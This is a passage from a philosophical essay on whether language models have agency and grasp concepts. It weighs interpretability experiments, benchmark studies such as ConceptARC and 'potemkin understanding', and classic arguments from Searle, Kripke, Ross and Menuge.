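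*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the results of different possible actions as the essential property of an agent. Chai and Railton think that LLMs can do something like this when they answer "what if" questions, though so far only in a shallow way. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) require an agent's history, abilities and surroundings to influence its goals as well as its actions. They suggest that an LLM might meet this requirement with the right architecture and extra modules. According to Chai and Railton, most AI agents now have components for memory, planning and tool use, but people still set most of the agents' goals.

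The claim that LLM agents meet the two most demanding accounts has much less support. When an agent refuses a request because it breaks a rule, the agent may be holding back a desire it disapproves of, but it may equally be that one trained tendency is overriding another, which can happen in a wanton too. Dung thinks that acting for reasons may require the ability to examine one's reasons and endorse or reject them. An LLM can easily write such an examination, so the evidence has to come from whether the examination changes what the LLM does next.

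### The objection from prompting

Another objection is that AI systems do nothing until someone tells them to. Dung says that an autonomous system must at least be able to start its own behaviour, and that ChatGPT can't because it waits for a prompt. List quotes Sven Nyholm, who argued in 2018 that we should see what such machines do as a collaboration in which people "initiate, supervise, and manage" the machine's part.

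List replies that a system can be an agent while it carries out a task and dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. The active phase can also be very long. He imagines a military drone that guards a coastline and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. He thinks initiative is a matter of degree and depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are.

A firefighter who sleeps until the alarm rings is a better comparison than a hibernating animal, because the animal wakes up by itself. The alarm starts the firefighter's work, but she puts out the fire. The booking system could also easily be connected to a timer so that it looks for fares every morning, and it would be strange if adding a timer could turn a non-agent into an agent.

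A system can also show initiative within a task. In an example from Chai and Railton, someone asks a system to buy a cinema ticket, and it checks the showings and reviews without further instructions. So the need for a prompt is a weak reason to deny agency. A stronger reason is that the prompt usually supplies the goal as well as the signal to start. This raises the question of whose goal it is, and using a timer to start the system doesn't answer it.

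### What the argument needs

The first premise of the argument against machine agency is that human agency depends on concepts and free choice. To conclude that machines do not act as we do, its defenders need these capacities to be part of what "agent" means when applied to people, rather than additions to a sense of the word that also covers animals and machines.

If it is only a layer, the woman, a toddler and a dog all act in the same sense when they reach for something they want. The woman can also reflect on whether to reach for it, which may be why we hold her responsible and not the dog. A machine without this layer could still be an agent in a sense that applies to humans. It would lack something important, but things would not merely happen to it.

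Toddlers are the best evidence that agency comes in layers. A toddler who throws her cup on the floor has done something, whereas tripping over it is something that happens to her. A definition of agency that puts both events in the same class fails to explain the difference between them. Adults also do much of what they do in a day without consulting any principle. Even Frankfurt and Korsgaard, whose accounts are demanding, do not deny this. Frankfurt's wantons act on their desires but lack personhood, and Korsgaard holds that other animals act too, on principles that instinct supplies.

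*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* recommends that AI researchers call an entity an "agent" only if something can be "up to" it. This is narrower than the textbook sense, but it may still be too broad for the argument, since whether a toddler drinks her milk seems, at least sometimes, to be up to her.

Defenders can reply that reason transforms the other capacities instead of being added to them. Matthew Boyle has argued for a view of this kind. On this view, the woman can always ask whether the cup is worth wanting, and her desire for it depends on what she takes to be good about it. Her desire is therefore not just a dog's desire with reflection added. "Wants" and "acts" would then have a different sense for her than for the dog, even when she reaches without thinking.

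This is a serious position, but its defenders have to explain why we seem to explain a two-year-old's reaching for a cup in the same way as we do when the child is six. It also excludes machines only if they cannot have reason. People who say they cannot usually argue that machines do not grasp concepts.

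## What it is to understand a concept

Someone could train a parrot to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The bird might be right every time, even about buses and apples it had never seen. A four-year-old who says "red" at the same things also knows that a red ball has a colour, that it isn't green, and that a scarlet ribbon is red too. She can use the word when nothing red is in sight, for example to ask for a red bicycle.

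The American philosopher Robert Brandom uses the parrot to argue that sorting things reliably is not enough to have a concept. He makes the same point with iron, which rusts when wet but not when dry, although nobody thinks it has the concept of wetness. People who deny that machines understand anything can therefore accept that some machines, such as spam filters, sort things very well. The dispute is about whether a machine could also have what the child has and the parrot lacks. Philosophers and scientists describe this ability in at least five ways, and each description calls for different evidence.

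### Abstraction

In Aristotle's account, we see one dog after another, remember them, and eventually grasp what it is to be a dog, which applies equally to dogs we will never meet. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas explained how we do this. The senses supply an image of one brown dog on one rug. A power he called the agent intellect then leaves out what belongs only to this dog, such as its colour and position, and keeps the nature it shares with all other dogs. Aquinas thought that animals have the images but lack this power. He also thought that the intellect has no bodily organ, a view Adler later defended.

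On this account, a thinker has a concept only if an act of abstraction produced it. Talking and reasoning about dogs in general is a sign of that act rather than the act itself.

A concept of this kind is not a mental picture, as Descartes showed with a thousand-sided figure in the sixth of his *Meditations* (1641). We can both understand and picture a triangle. We can understand a thousand-sided figure just as well, and anyone who knows the formula can work out that its angles add up to 179,640 degrees. But the best picture we can form of it is a vague many-sided shape, which would do equally well for a figure with ten thousand sides, even though that is a different concept.

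Most of us understand what a thousand-sided figure is without having seen one, so a language model trained only on text doesn't need to have seen one either. But we learned what a side is from figures we could see, so the example doesn't show that we could do without perception altogether. A critic can say that such a model has nothing comparable to start from.

Ayn Rand gave a different account of abstraction in *Introduction to Objectivist Epistemology* (first published 1966–67). In one of her examples, a child notices that a match, a pencil and a stick all have length, but in different amounts. The child forms the concept of length by keeping the attribute and omitting the measurements. Every length must have some measurement, but it can be any measurement. The child forms the concept of a table in a similar way, keeping the flat, level surface and the supports and omitting the exact height,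 shape and material. The child also needs to contrast tables with other objects, such as chairs and beds, to see that tables belong together. The child can later combine the concepts of table, chair and bed into the wider concept of furniture.

Someone who has formed a concept in this way should be able to apply it to cases whose measurements are unlike any they have met. A machine seems able to meet this part of the theory, since a program can find a dimension that its examples share and ignore where each one lies on it. *Can the Objectivist Epistemology Revolutionize Language Models?* (2025), a post on the philosopher Harry Binswanger's forum, suggests building something like concept formation into AI, although the writer had not yet worked out how. But Rand also held that thinking in concepts takes an effort that a person chooses to make, so anyone who accepts this part of her theory will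 want evidence that a machine can choose as well as abstract.

### Inference and recombination

Wilfrid Sellars argued in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) that nobody can have the concept of green without having many other concepts. Robert Brandom developed this into the view that a concept is its role in inference. On this view, to have the concept of red is to know what justifies calling something red, what follows from it and what it rules out. A child who has the concept can infer "red" from "scarlet" and "coloured" from "red", and she rejects "green". A parrot that says "red" draws no conclusion from it.

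On this account, the inferences people make and accept are the evidence of understanding, and there is no further inner act to look for. Brandom adds that someone who makes a claim takes responsibility for it and is obliged to give reasons if others challenge it. Whether a machine could do that depends partly on how people treat it, so testing the machine alone won't answer the question.

A common objection is that nobody can say which inferences are essential to understanding a concept. A person who thinks whales are fish draws some wrong conclusions about whales, but she still seems to have the concept, because otherwise her mistakes would not be about whales. So a machine, like a person, can make a few bad inferences and still understand a concept.

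Gareth Evans proposed a different kind of test in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his generality constraint, anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G". Someone who can think that Oslo is cold and that Lisbon is crowded can also think that Oslo is crowded. Evans limited the constraint to combinations that make sense, so it does not cover the thought that Oslo is divisible by three. He based the constraint on the view that thinking that Oslo is cold uses two separate abilities, one for thinking of Oslo and another for thinking of something as cold. A parrot trained to give one response to a whole situation does not have separate abilities to recombine.

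The constraint works better as a requirement for understanding than as proof of it, because a program with a hundred names and a hundred adjectives could print all ten thousand combinations without thinking anything.

Many cognitive scientists and AI researchers use "concept" in a more modest sense, to mean an internal representation of a type of thing that many different processes can use. The same representation of dogs might help a system to recognise a dog, answer a question about one and plan a route that avoids one. To find such a concept, researchers have to look inside the system, change the representation and see whether behaviour changes accordingly, because an internal state can correlate with the presence of dogs without affecting what the system does.

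### Concepts inside language models

In March 2025, Anthropic published research on how one of its Claude models handles several languages. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. According to The Decoder, it first activated a representation shared between the languages, then produced the word in the right one. Larger models shared more between languages than smaller ones. A reader's review by ht0324, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explains that the researchers could replace one part of the calculation at a time, changing "opposite" to "synonym", "small" to "hot", or one language to another. A given replacement needed about the same strength in every language. The researchers interpreted this as "a shared abstract space where meanings exist" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

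Similar evidence about grammar comes from models that Anthropic did not build. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) examined number, gender and tense in two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. When the researchers removed only the features that several languages shared, a program for identifying these properties did little better than chance in any language. These results count against the idea that a model simply learns a separate set of word associations for each language.

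*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a more direct test. Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers, and a change to the list is a step in some direction. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts so that the direction would not depend on any one of them. They could then see which words were active inside the model and swap one for another without changing the rest of the numbers.

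Researchers had a model complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

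The researchers also exchanged the answers, to check whether the direction for "spider" simply contains part of the direction for "8". Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers, as it should if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" simply contained part of the direction for "8", both exchanges would have worked at the same depth.

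Another of their experiments comes close to testing Evans's constraint. They swapped "France" for "China" in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent, making exactly the same change each time, and the model then gave the answers for China. They tested four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions about each. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

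A system that had only learned whole sentences should not respond like this, because changing one shared part would not affect all the answers in the right way. But the success rate was only 40%, or 53% at double strength, and it was high for countries and low for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly active. The model may do arithmetic with small numbers somewhere else, or the method may miss the representations the model uses, because the method covers only concepts that a single token can name. These trials also do not show how far the ability extends beyond familiar facts about countries and animals.

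In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni answered in 2023 with a network that seemed to recombine words as people do. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports tests of that network on its original artificial language and on others with slightly different rules. The network got some combinations wrong, and even small changes to its training could make it plainly unsystematic. It is far smaller and more specialised than an LLM, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows how easily success on one set of combinations can suggest a general ability that isn't there.

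Anthropic's 2026 experiments also found something like the difference between the parrot and the child within a single model. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar for all eight passages tested.

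Continuing a text in the right language is like the parrot's skill, because the model responds correctly to Spanish without using the representation that the researchers changed. Naming an author is more like what the child does, because the model infers the author from the language. The two tasks depend on partly separate processes, so critics who think an LLM only continues text by habit have to explain why the change affected one task but not the other.

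If a concept is a reusable internal representation, these experiments are good evidence that language models have concepts. They also support the inferential account, though less directly, by showing that the model's conclusions depend on the concept as they should. Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own models. *J-Space*, a post on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but it is far from an independent replication of the main results.

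### Correct definitions and wrong uses

The best-known evidence on the other side is that models can misapply concepts they define correctly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from poetry. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. The researchers then gave it a short poem with a missing word that had to rhyme with "out", and it supplied "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

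"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to find the mistake. The paper defines an interpretation as a rule that classifies every possible example or definition of a concept as valid or invalid. A set of questions is a "keystone" if the only human interpretation that gets all of them right is the correct one. If a model can have interpretations that no human has, it may answer every question in a keystone correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages in the story about Grigory Potemkin.

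Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still misjudged whether something was an example of it about 28% of the time (guessing would give 50%). They failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit one. The paper reports the 28% error rate as 0.55, because it doubles the rate so that 1 means guessing. The version in the conference proceedings prints 0.44, but the figures for the seven models average 0.55 in both versions.

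In another test, a model produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o was inconsistent about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, was inconsistent less than 2% of the time. But o3-mini did worse when the models had to write new questions about a concept, answer them and grade the answers. Its grades were wrong in 33% of cases, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

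These failures are most serious on the inferential account, because applying a definition to an example is one of the inferences that make up the concept. However, a model that classifies 72% of examples correctly is not in the parrot's position, and the objection about whales applies to it too. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but did not give people the same tasks. Some students can also recite a definition without being able to apply it.

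The models in the main test date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. Studies from 2026 have found related problems. One of them, *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers themselves. With written reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging on one type of task. At listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower. Under different conditions, the gap for GPT-5.1 shrank to almost nothing. People also find it easier to recognise a right answer than to think of all of them, so this gap is weaker evidence of a failure to understand than the poem is.

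*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a closer parallel to the poem. A model correctly described a quantity as the average over a layer, then used it in its calculation as the flow through a surface. The researchers also set problems in which the usual method no longer applied, and worked out in advance the wrong answer that method would give. On the clearest of these problems, seven of the nine model configurations gave exactly that answer. Reasoning reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

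Reasoning can even make things worse. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice when someone has falsified a definition. Every model accepted 69 of the false definitions. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. One definition described a standby element as taking over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure must be in the primary element. Sometimes a reasoning model mentioned the problem and accepted the definition anyway. On the inferential account, this is the worst kind of failure, because the model had the relevant fact but did not draw the conclusion from it.

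### Right answers from other rules

A model can also give the right answer without using the concept a test is meant to measure. Each puzzle in the ConceptARC collection uses one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". It shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports that people did far better than the machines of the time. Mitchell (2023) found in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that GPT-4 was also well behind.

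By 2025, one model had caught up with people on these puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of them to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. o3 solved up to 77% when it received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. People, who saw the grids as pictures, solved 73%.

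The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This worked, but only because of which numbers happened to stand for the colours. The researchers classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended or wrong. The table shows the results when the models could also write and run programs:

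| Model | Solved as text | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Solved as images | Intended rule found for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

About 7% of people's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, although the researchers could not classify another 19% of the human rules. A model may not have solved the puzzle using the rule it stated, but its grid matched that rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

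When given images, the models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Test scores can therefore underestimate a model's grasp of a concept as well as overestimate it. The failures with images were partly due to misreading them, since the models often got the size of the grid wrong.

Rand's theory describes Claude's mistake rather well. To form the concept of the middle, a solver should omit measurements such as the particular colour, but Claude's rule depends on the colour. Yet the rule fits every example, and it uses concepts such as frequency and order. Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect, and they acknowledge that people might take the same shortcuts if they saw numbers instead of colours, though nobody has tested this. The result does establish that when several rules lead to a correct answer, that answer is weak evidence for any particular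 concept.

A larger test makes such shortcuts less useful. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with ten test grids, so that a rule that worked by coincidence would usually fail on some grids. They tested newer models, but only ones that anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right on average, with 83% for the concept of a centre but only 33% for counting. No model got all ten grids right on more than 24% of the puzzles.

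That figure is lower than we would expect from models with reliable concepts. But if a model had a 63% chance of getting each grid right regardless of the puzzle, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. So the models must have had a rule that worked consistently for some puzzles and not for others.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of different puzzles. These formed groups mostly by what happened to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them. Puzzles about moving things were often close together even when their rules and scenes were quite different. Puzzles about "inside and outside" did not form a group in the same way. If a concept is a reusable representation, the models seem to have concepts of moving and removing, but there is less evidence that they have the concepts the puzzles are meant to test. A person might well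 sort the puzzles by what happens to the objects too.

### An account that no experiment can test

None of these results could settle the matter for a follower of Aquinas who holds that only an immaterial intellect can abstract. Even if exchanging "France" for "China" had worked in all 192 trials, that person could reply with Adler's argument that a concept is universal, whereas a pattern of numbers in a machine is particular. Failure in every trial would not have supported the view either, because the view excludes machines whatever they do.

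Adler was willing to give up the view if a machine could converse, but the account of abstraction does not require that concession. If conversation is not evidence of abstraction, though, we could not test whether other people abstract either. We would have to assume that they do, because they are the same kind of being as we are and we know that we abstract. A follower of Aquinas may find that assumption reasonable, and an account can be true even if no experiment can test it. But defenders of the account would have to show by argument alone that nothing made only of matter could grasp a universal.

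## Arguments that no machine can understand

Philosophers have tried to show by argument alone that machines cannot understand. John Searle's argument, the best known, is about computer programs rather than physical things in general, and he thought that the brain is a machine that thinks. Others have gone further and argued that nothing physical could add two numbers, see why a rule of logic is true, or do mathematics as people do.

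### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but a program with a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants could answer that he did not. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

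Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined doing a computer program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and the symbols he hands back as answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand them.

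The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the core of this in three steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone or anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough.

Searle's conclusion leaves room for thinking machines. He believed that an artefact with nerve cells sufficiently like ours could think, and that Martians made of different stuff might think too. He compared the question about Martians to whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry other than that of chlorophyll. He denied that anything could understand solely because it runs a certain program. He held that understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, but he did not say which of them matter,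 so his argument gives no test for which machines have them.

### Intrinsic and derived intentionality

Searle explained the result by saying that a program has syntax but no semantics. It follows rules for handling symbols by their shape, but the symbols mean nothing to it. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, and they distinguish between intrinsic and derived intentionality. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, illustrates the intrinsic kind with a person who sees a dog and thinks there is a dog in the yard. The thought means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only derived intentionality. Its display is about the temperature because people read it that way, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken.

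Keshet puts language models in the same class as the thermometer partly because of Searle's argument, so the classification cannot independently support that argument. Keshet also needs to explain what gives the thought about the dog its meaning, since a pattern of firing nerve cells does not obviously mean anything by itself either.

### The systems reply

Many critics accept that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but point out that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the notes he makes. He does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody claimed that the processor understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

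This answer assumes that everything in a person's head belongs to that person's mind. In a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole imagines someone outside writing in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not give Searle's height or his breakfast, and his beliefs and memories have no effect on them. Cole argues that if the program creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to a second mind with its own beliefs, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about that mind.

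The physicist Roger Penrose imagines a room the size of India whose inhabitants carry out a computer program by hand. He finds it hard to believe that their work would produce an understanding separate from their own. But it is just as hard to see how billions of cells that understand nothing could produce understanding, and we know that they do, unless a soul is responsible.

The argument depends on its first step, which a defender of AI can reject by saying that running the program creates understanding somewhere other than in whoever runs it. Searle thought only an ideology could make that reply plausible. This does not refute the reply, but his critics have not shown that the system understands either. Good answers still do not prove understanding, because we can describe a process that produces them and reasonably wonder whether anything in it understands.

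### Robots and symbol grounding

Another reply is to give the computer a body. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen and eaten one, so a computer with cameras and arms might learn what the word means in the same way. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are only more symbols.

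Defenders of the robot reply counter that a symbol's meaning depends partly on what it is connected to outside the system, whether or not anyone inside knows about the connection. A cell in the visual part of the brain has no information about where its signals come from, yet its activity helps a person see a hamburger.

In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), Stevan Harnad compared the Chinese room to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to the ability to recognise things through the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn what a zebra is from the description "a striped horse". He suggested that neural networks could learn to recognise the basic categories, so he thought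 a machine might achieve this grounding.

Keshet applies the problem to language models. He argues that a model trained only on text processes relations between tokens and has no access to what they refer to. He extends a weaker version of this argument to models that also take in images or sound. These models often describe things that are not there, because they rely too much on the text and too little on the image. But such errors are evidence about how well today's models use images, and engineers can reduce them. They do not support the claim that a computer's symbols could never have a meaning of their own.

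The model that learned the Othello board from lists of moves suggests that even text alone may provide more than Keshet allows. Models for controlling robots come closer still to what Harnad had in mind. They turn a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the red cup" into movements of an arm. If the arm picks up a green cup instead, the error is in what happened to the cups and not just in how someone reads a display. A critic can reply that picking up the green cup is an error only by a standard that people chose. The dispute is then about whether the system has standards of its own, rather than whether its symbols have any connection to the world.

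### Ross on plus and quus

James Ross, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that machines could not even add. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argues that something physical can at most simulate addition. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, defends the argument, which has two premises:

1. When people add or reason by a rule of logic, there is a fact about exactly which function or rule they are following.
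2. Nothing physical ever settles which function or rule it follows.
3. So adding and reasoning by a rule cannot be physical processes.

Ross calls thinking of this kind determinate, in a sense unrelated to determinism. Even if each state of a calculator completely determines the next, which function it computes may still be indeterminate in Ross's sense.

The support for the second premise comes from an example in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke defined a function called quus:

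x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same result when both numbers are below 57, so both give 50 for 20 and 30. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. If a calculator has only ever worked on numbers below 57, all its results fit both functions. Testing it on larger numbers would rule out this version of quus, but not a version that first differs from addition at numbers larger than those tested. Ross's own example differs from addition only after 10⁴⁰ years, when no calculator will be left to test.

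An engineer who opened the calculator would find that its circuit adds column by column and carries in the same way each time, and that no part of it checks whether a number has reached 57. So quus is a poor description of how it works. But every real circuit can handle only a limited number of digits, and its parts wear out. Suppose a worn part makes the calculator answer 5 to some large sum. We call this a mistake because we built the calculator to add. Ross, who says the machine "adds the way puppets walk", can reply that, as far as physics is concerned, it computed some other function perfectly.

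### The same problem for people

Kripke invented quus to raise a doubt about people, not calculators. His sceptic asks a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 what makes it true that she meant plus by "plus" and not quus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists the answers Kripke considered, including her past behaviour, how she is disposed to answer, a mental image, a special feeling, a basic state of meaning addition, and her grasp of an abstract entity that singles addition out. Kripke argued on the sceptic's behalf that none of these is enough.

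Her dispositions don't settle what she means by the plus sign, for the same reason that the calculator's don't. If she means plus, there are infinitely many truths about how she ought to use the sign, as Paul Boghossian explains in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989). Her dispositions don't match all of these truths, because some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime and she sometimes forgets to carry. Supposing that her mind is immaterial does not obviously help, because the sceptic can also ask what makes an immaterial state a state of meaning plus.

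Ross anticipated the objection that people, too, only simulate adding. He argued that nobody can coherently say this, because saying it requires defining adding, and defining adding already requires a thought about that function and no other. Feser makes the same point about modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". He says that anyone who argues that nobody ever really follows this rule will have to follow some such rule in the argument.

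This is a reasonable defence of the first premise, but it does not support the second. Even if it is incoherent to deny that some of our thoughts are determinate, that does not explain what makes them determinate. The critic Peter Dillard compares the case to mitosis, in which a cell divides into two with the same chromosomes. He imagines "schmitosis", which matches mitosis for some enormous number of divisions and then differs. Any actual cell's history fits both, but nobody concludes that mitosis is immaterial. Feser replies that the argument is about meaning, and a dividing cell does not mean anything. He is right about the difference, but we still need a reason to think that an immaterial fact can settle what someone means when a physical fact cannot.

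Ross takes it as certain that a thought contains the whole function. This is close to saying that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic mental state, a view Kripke's sceptic rejected. If Ross can treat this as a basic fact about minds, other philosophers can treat it as a basic fact about certain organisms or machines. His second premise relies on a standard that human thought would also fail if he didn't exempt it.

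### Retraining a model on fallacies

*Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, Menuge's paper, accepts that a language model can learn modus ponens from examples, and perhaps check other reasoning against it. Menuge denies that the model has insight into the rule, by which he means understanding the reason why it is true. One of his arguments concerns what would make a thinker give the rule up:

1. Someone with insight into a rule keeps it, however much bad reasoning she meets.
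2. A model retrained on bad reasoning would quickly abandon modus ponens.
3. So the model never had insight into it.

Menuge's example of bad reasoning is affirming the consequent: if it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; therefore it is raining. The conclusion does not follow, because someone may have washed the streets. Menuge thinks that a student who has followed a proof of modus ponens could listen to such reasoning for months without becoming at all inclined to give up the rule.

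But retraining a model on bad arguments is quite different from making a student listen to them. The student can find the mistake in an argument and dismiss it. The training program adjusts the model's weights until the model is more likely to continue the arguments in the same way, even if it would have labelled every one of them invalid. Retraining is more like a disease that gradually alters the student's brain. If a stroke left a logician unable to follow modus ponens, we would not infer that she had never understood it.

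The parallel isn't exact, because learning in a classroom also changes the brain. But the student's own judgment affects which changes occur. To give a model a similar chance to judge the bad arguments, we would have to put them in the prompt and leave its weights alone. We would have to test whether it then gives up the rule, and the result may vary between models. The fact that some models accepted falsified definitions in software engineering is some evidence for Menuge, although those definitions are conventions and not laws of logic.

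People with insight into a rule can also give it up. In 1985, the logician Vann McGee published what he took to be a counterexample to modus ponens. Before the 1980 American election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, far behind. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it was not Reagan, it would be Anderson. But it was not reasonable to conclude that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to. Many philosophers think McGee was wrong, but hardly anyone would say he lacked insight into modus ponens.

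Menuge's second reason for denying that the model has insight is that the same method would have produced a false rule from bad data. He thinks the model is therefore right only by accident, like a stopped clock that happens to show the correct time. A better comparison is a working clock that someone set correctly. It is not right by accident, even though it would be wrong if someone had set it wrongly. The training text contains so much valid reasoning because people have found that it works, so the model's rule is connected to the truth in a way that a stopped clock's reading is not.

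### Necessary truth

Menuge also argues that a machine could never be justified in thinking that modus ponens must be true:

1. Learning from examples can show only that a rule is probably true.
2. A language model learns only from examples.
3. So it can never be justified in claiming that a rule is necessarily true.

The first premise is an old point, which Menuge supports with a passage from Kant. Experience can teach us that something is so, but not that it must be so. However many valid arguments someone has seen, experience alone can't rule out that the next one will fail.

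The usual way to show that modus ponens cannot fail is to check every case. P and Q can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Each rule can also be written as a single statement, for example "if P, and if P then Q, then Q":

| P | Q | If P then Q | Modus ponens as one statement | Affirming the consequent as one statement |
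|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | True | True |
| False | True | True | True | False |
| False | False | True | True | True |

Modus ponens is true in every row of the table, but affirming the consequent fails in the third, where there is no rain but the streets are wet. A short program can fill in the table, and because the rows cover every possible case, the result is not an estimate from past examples.

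The argument from necessity confuses how a system learned a method with what the method can prove. A student also learns to use truth tables from a finite number of examples, yet the finished table justifies her in saying that the rule always holds. A language model that has learned to construct a proof is in a similar position. Menuge can reply that the model does not see why four rows are enough, but this repeats the claim that it understands nothing, for which he relies on Searle. The argument from necessity therefore adds little independent support.

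### Contact with abstract objects

Menuge's argument would rule out understanding in every physical system, no matter how it learns. He argues that numbers, propositions and rules of logic are abstract objects outside space and time, so a computer cannot interact with them and therefore cannot gain insight into truths about them. Since people do have such insight, he concludes that they must have an immaterial soul, which he thinks can perceive abstract objects directly, without the senses.

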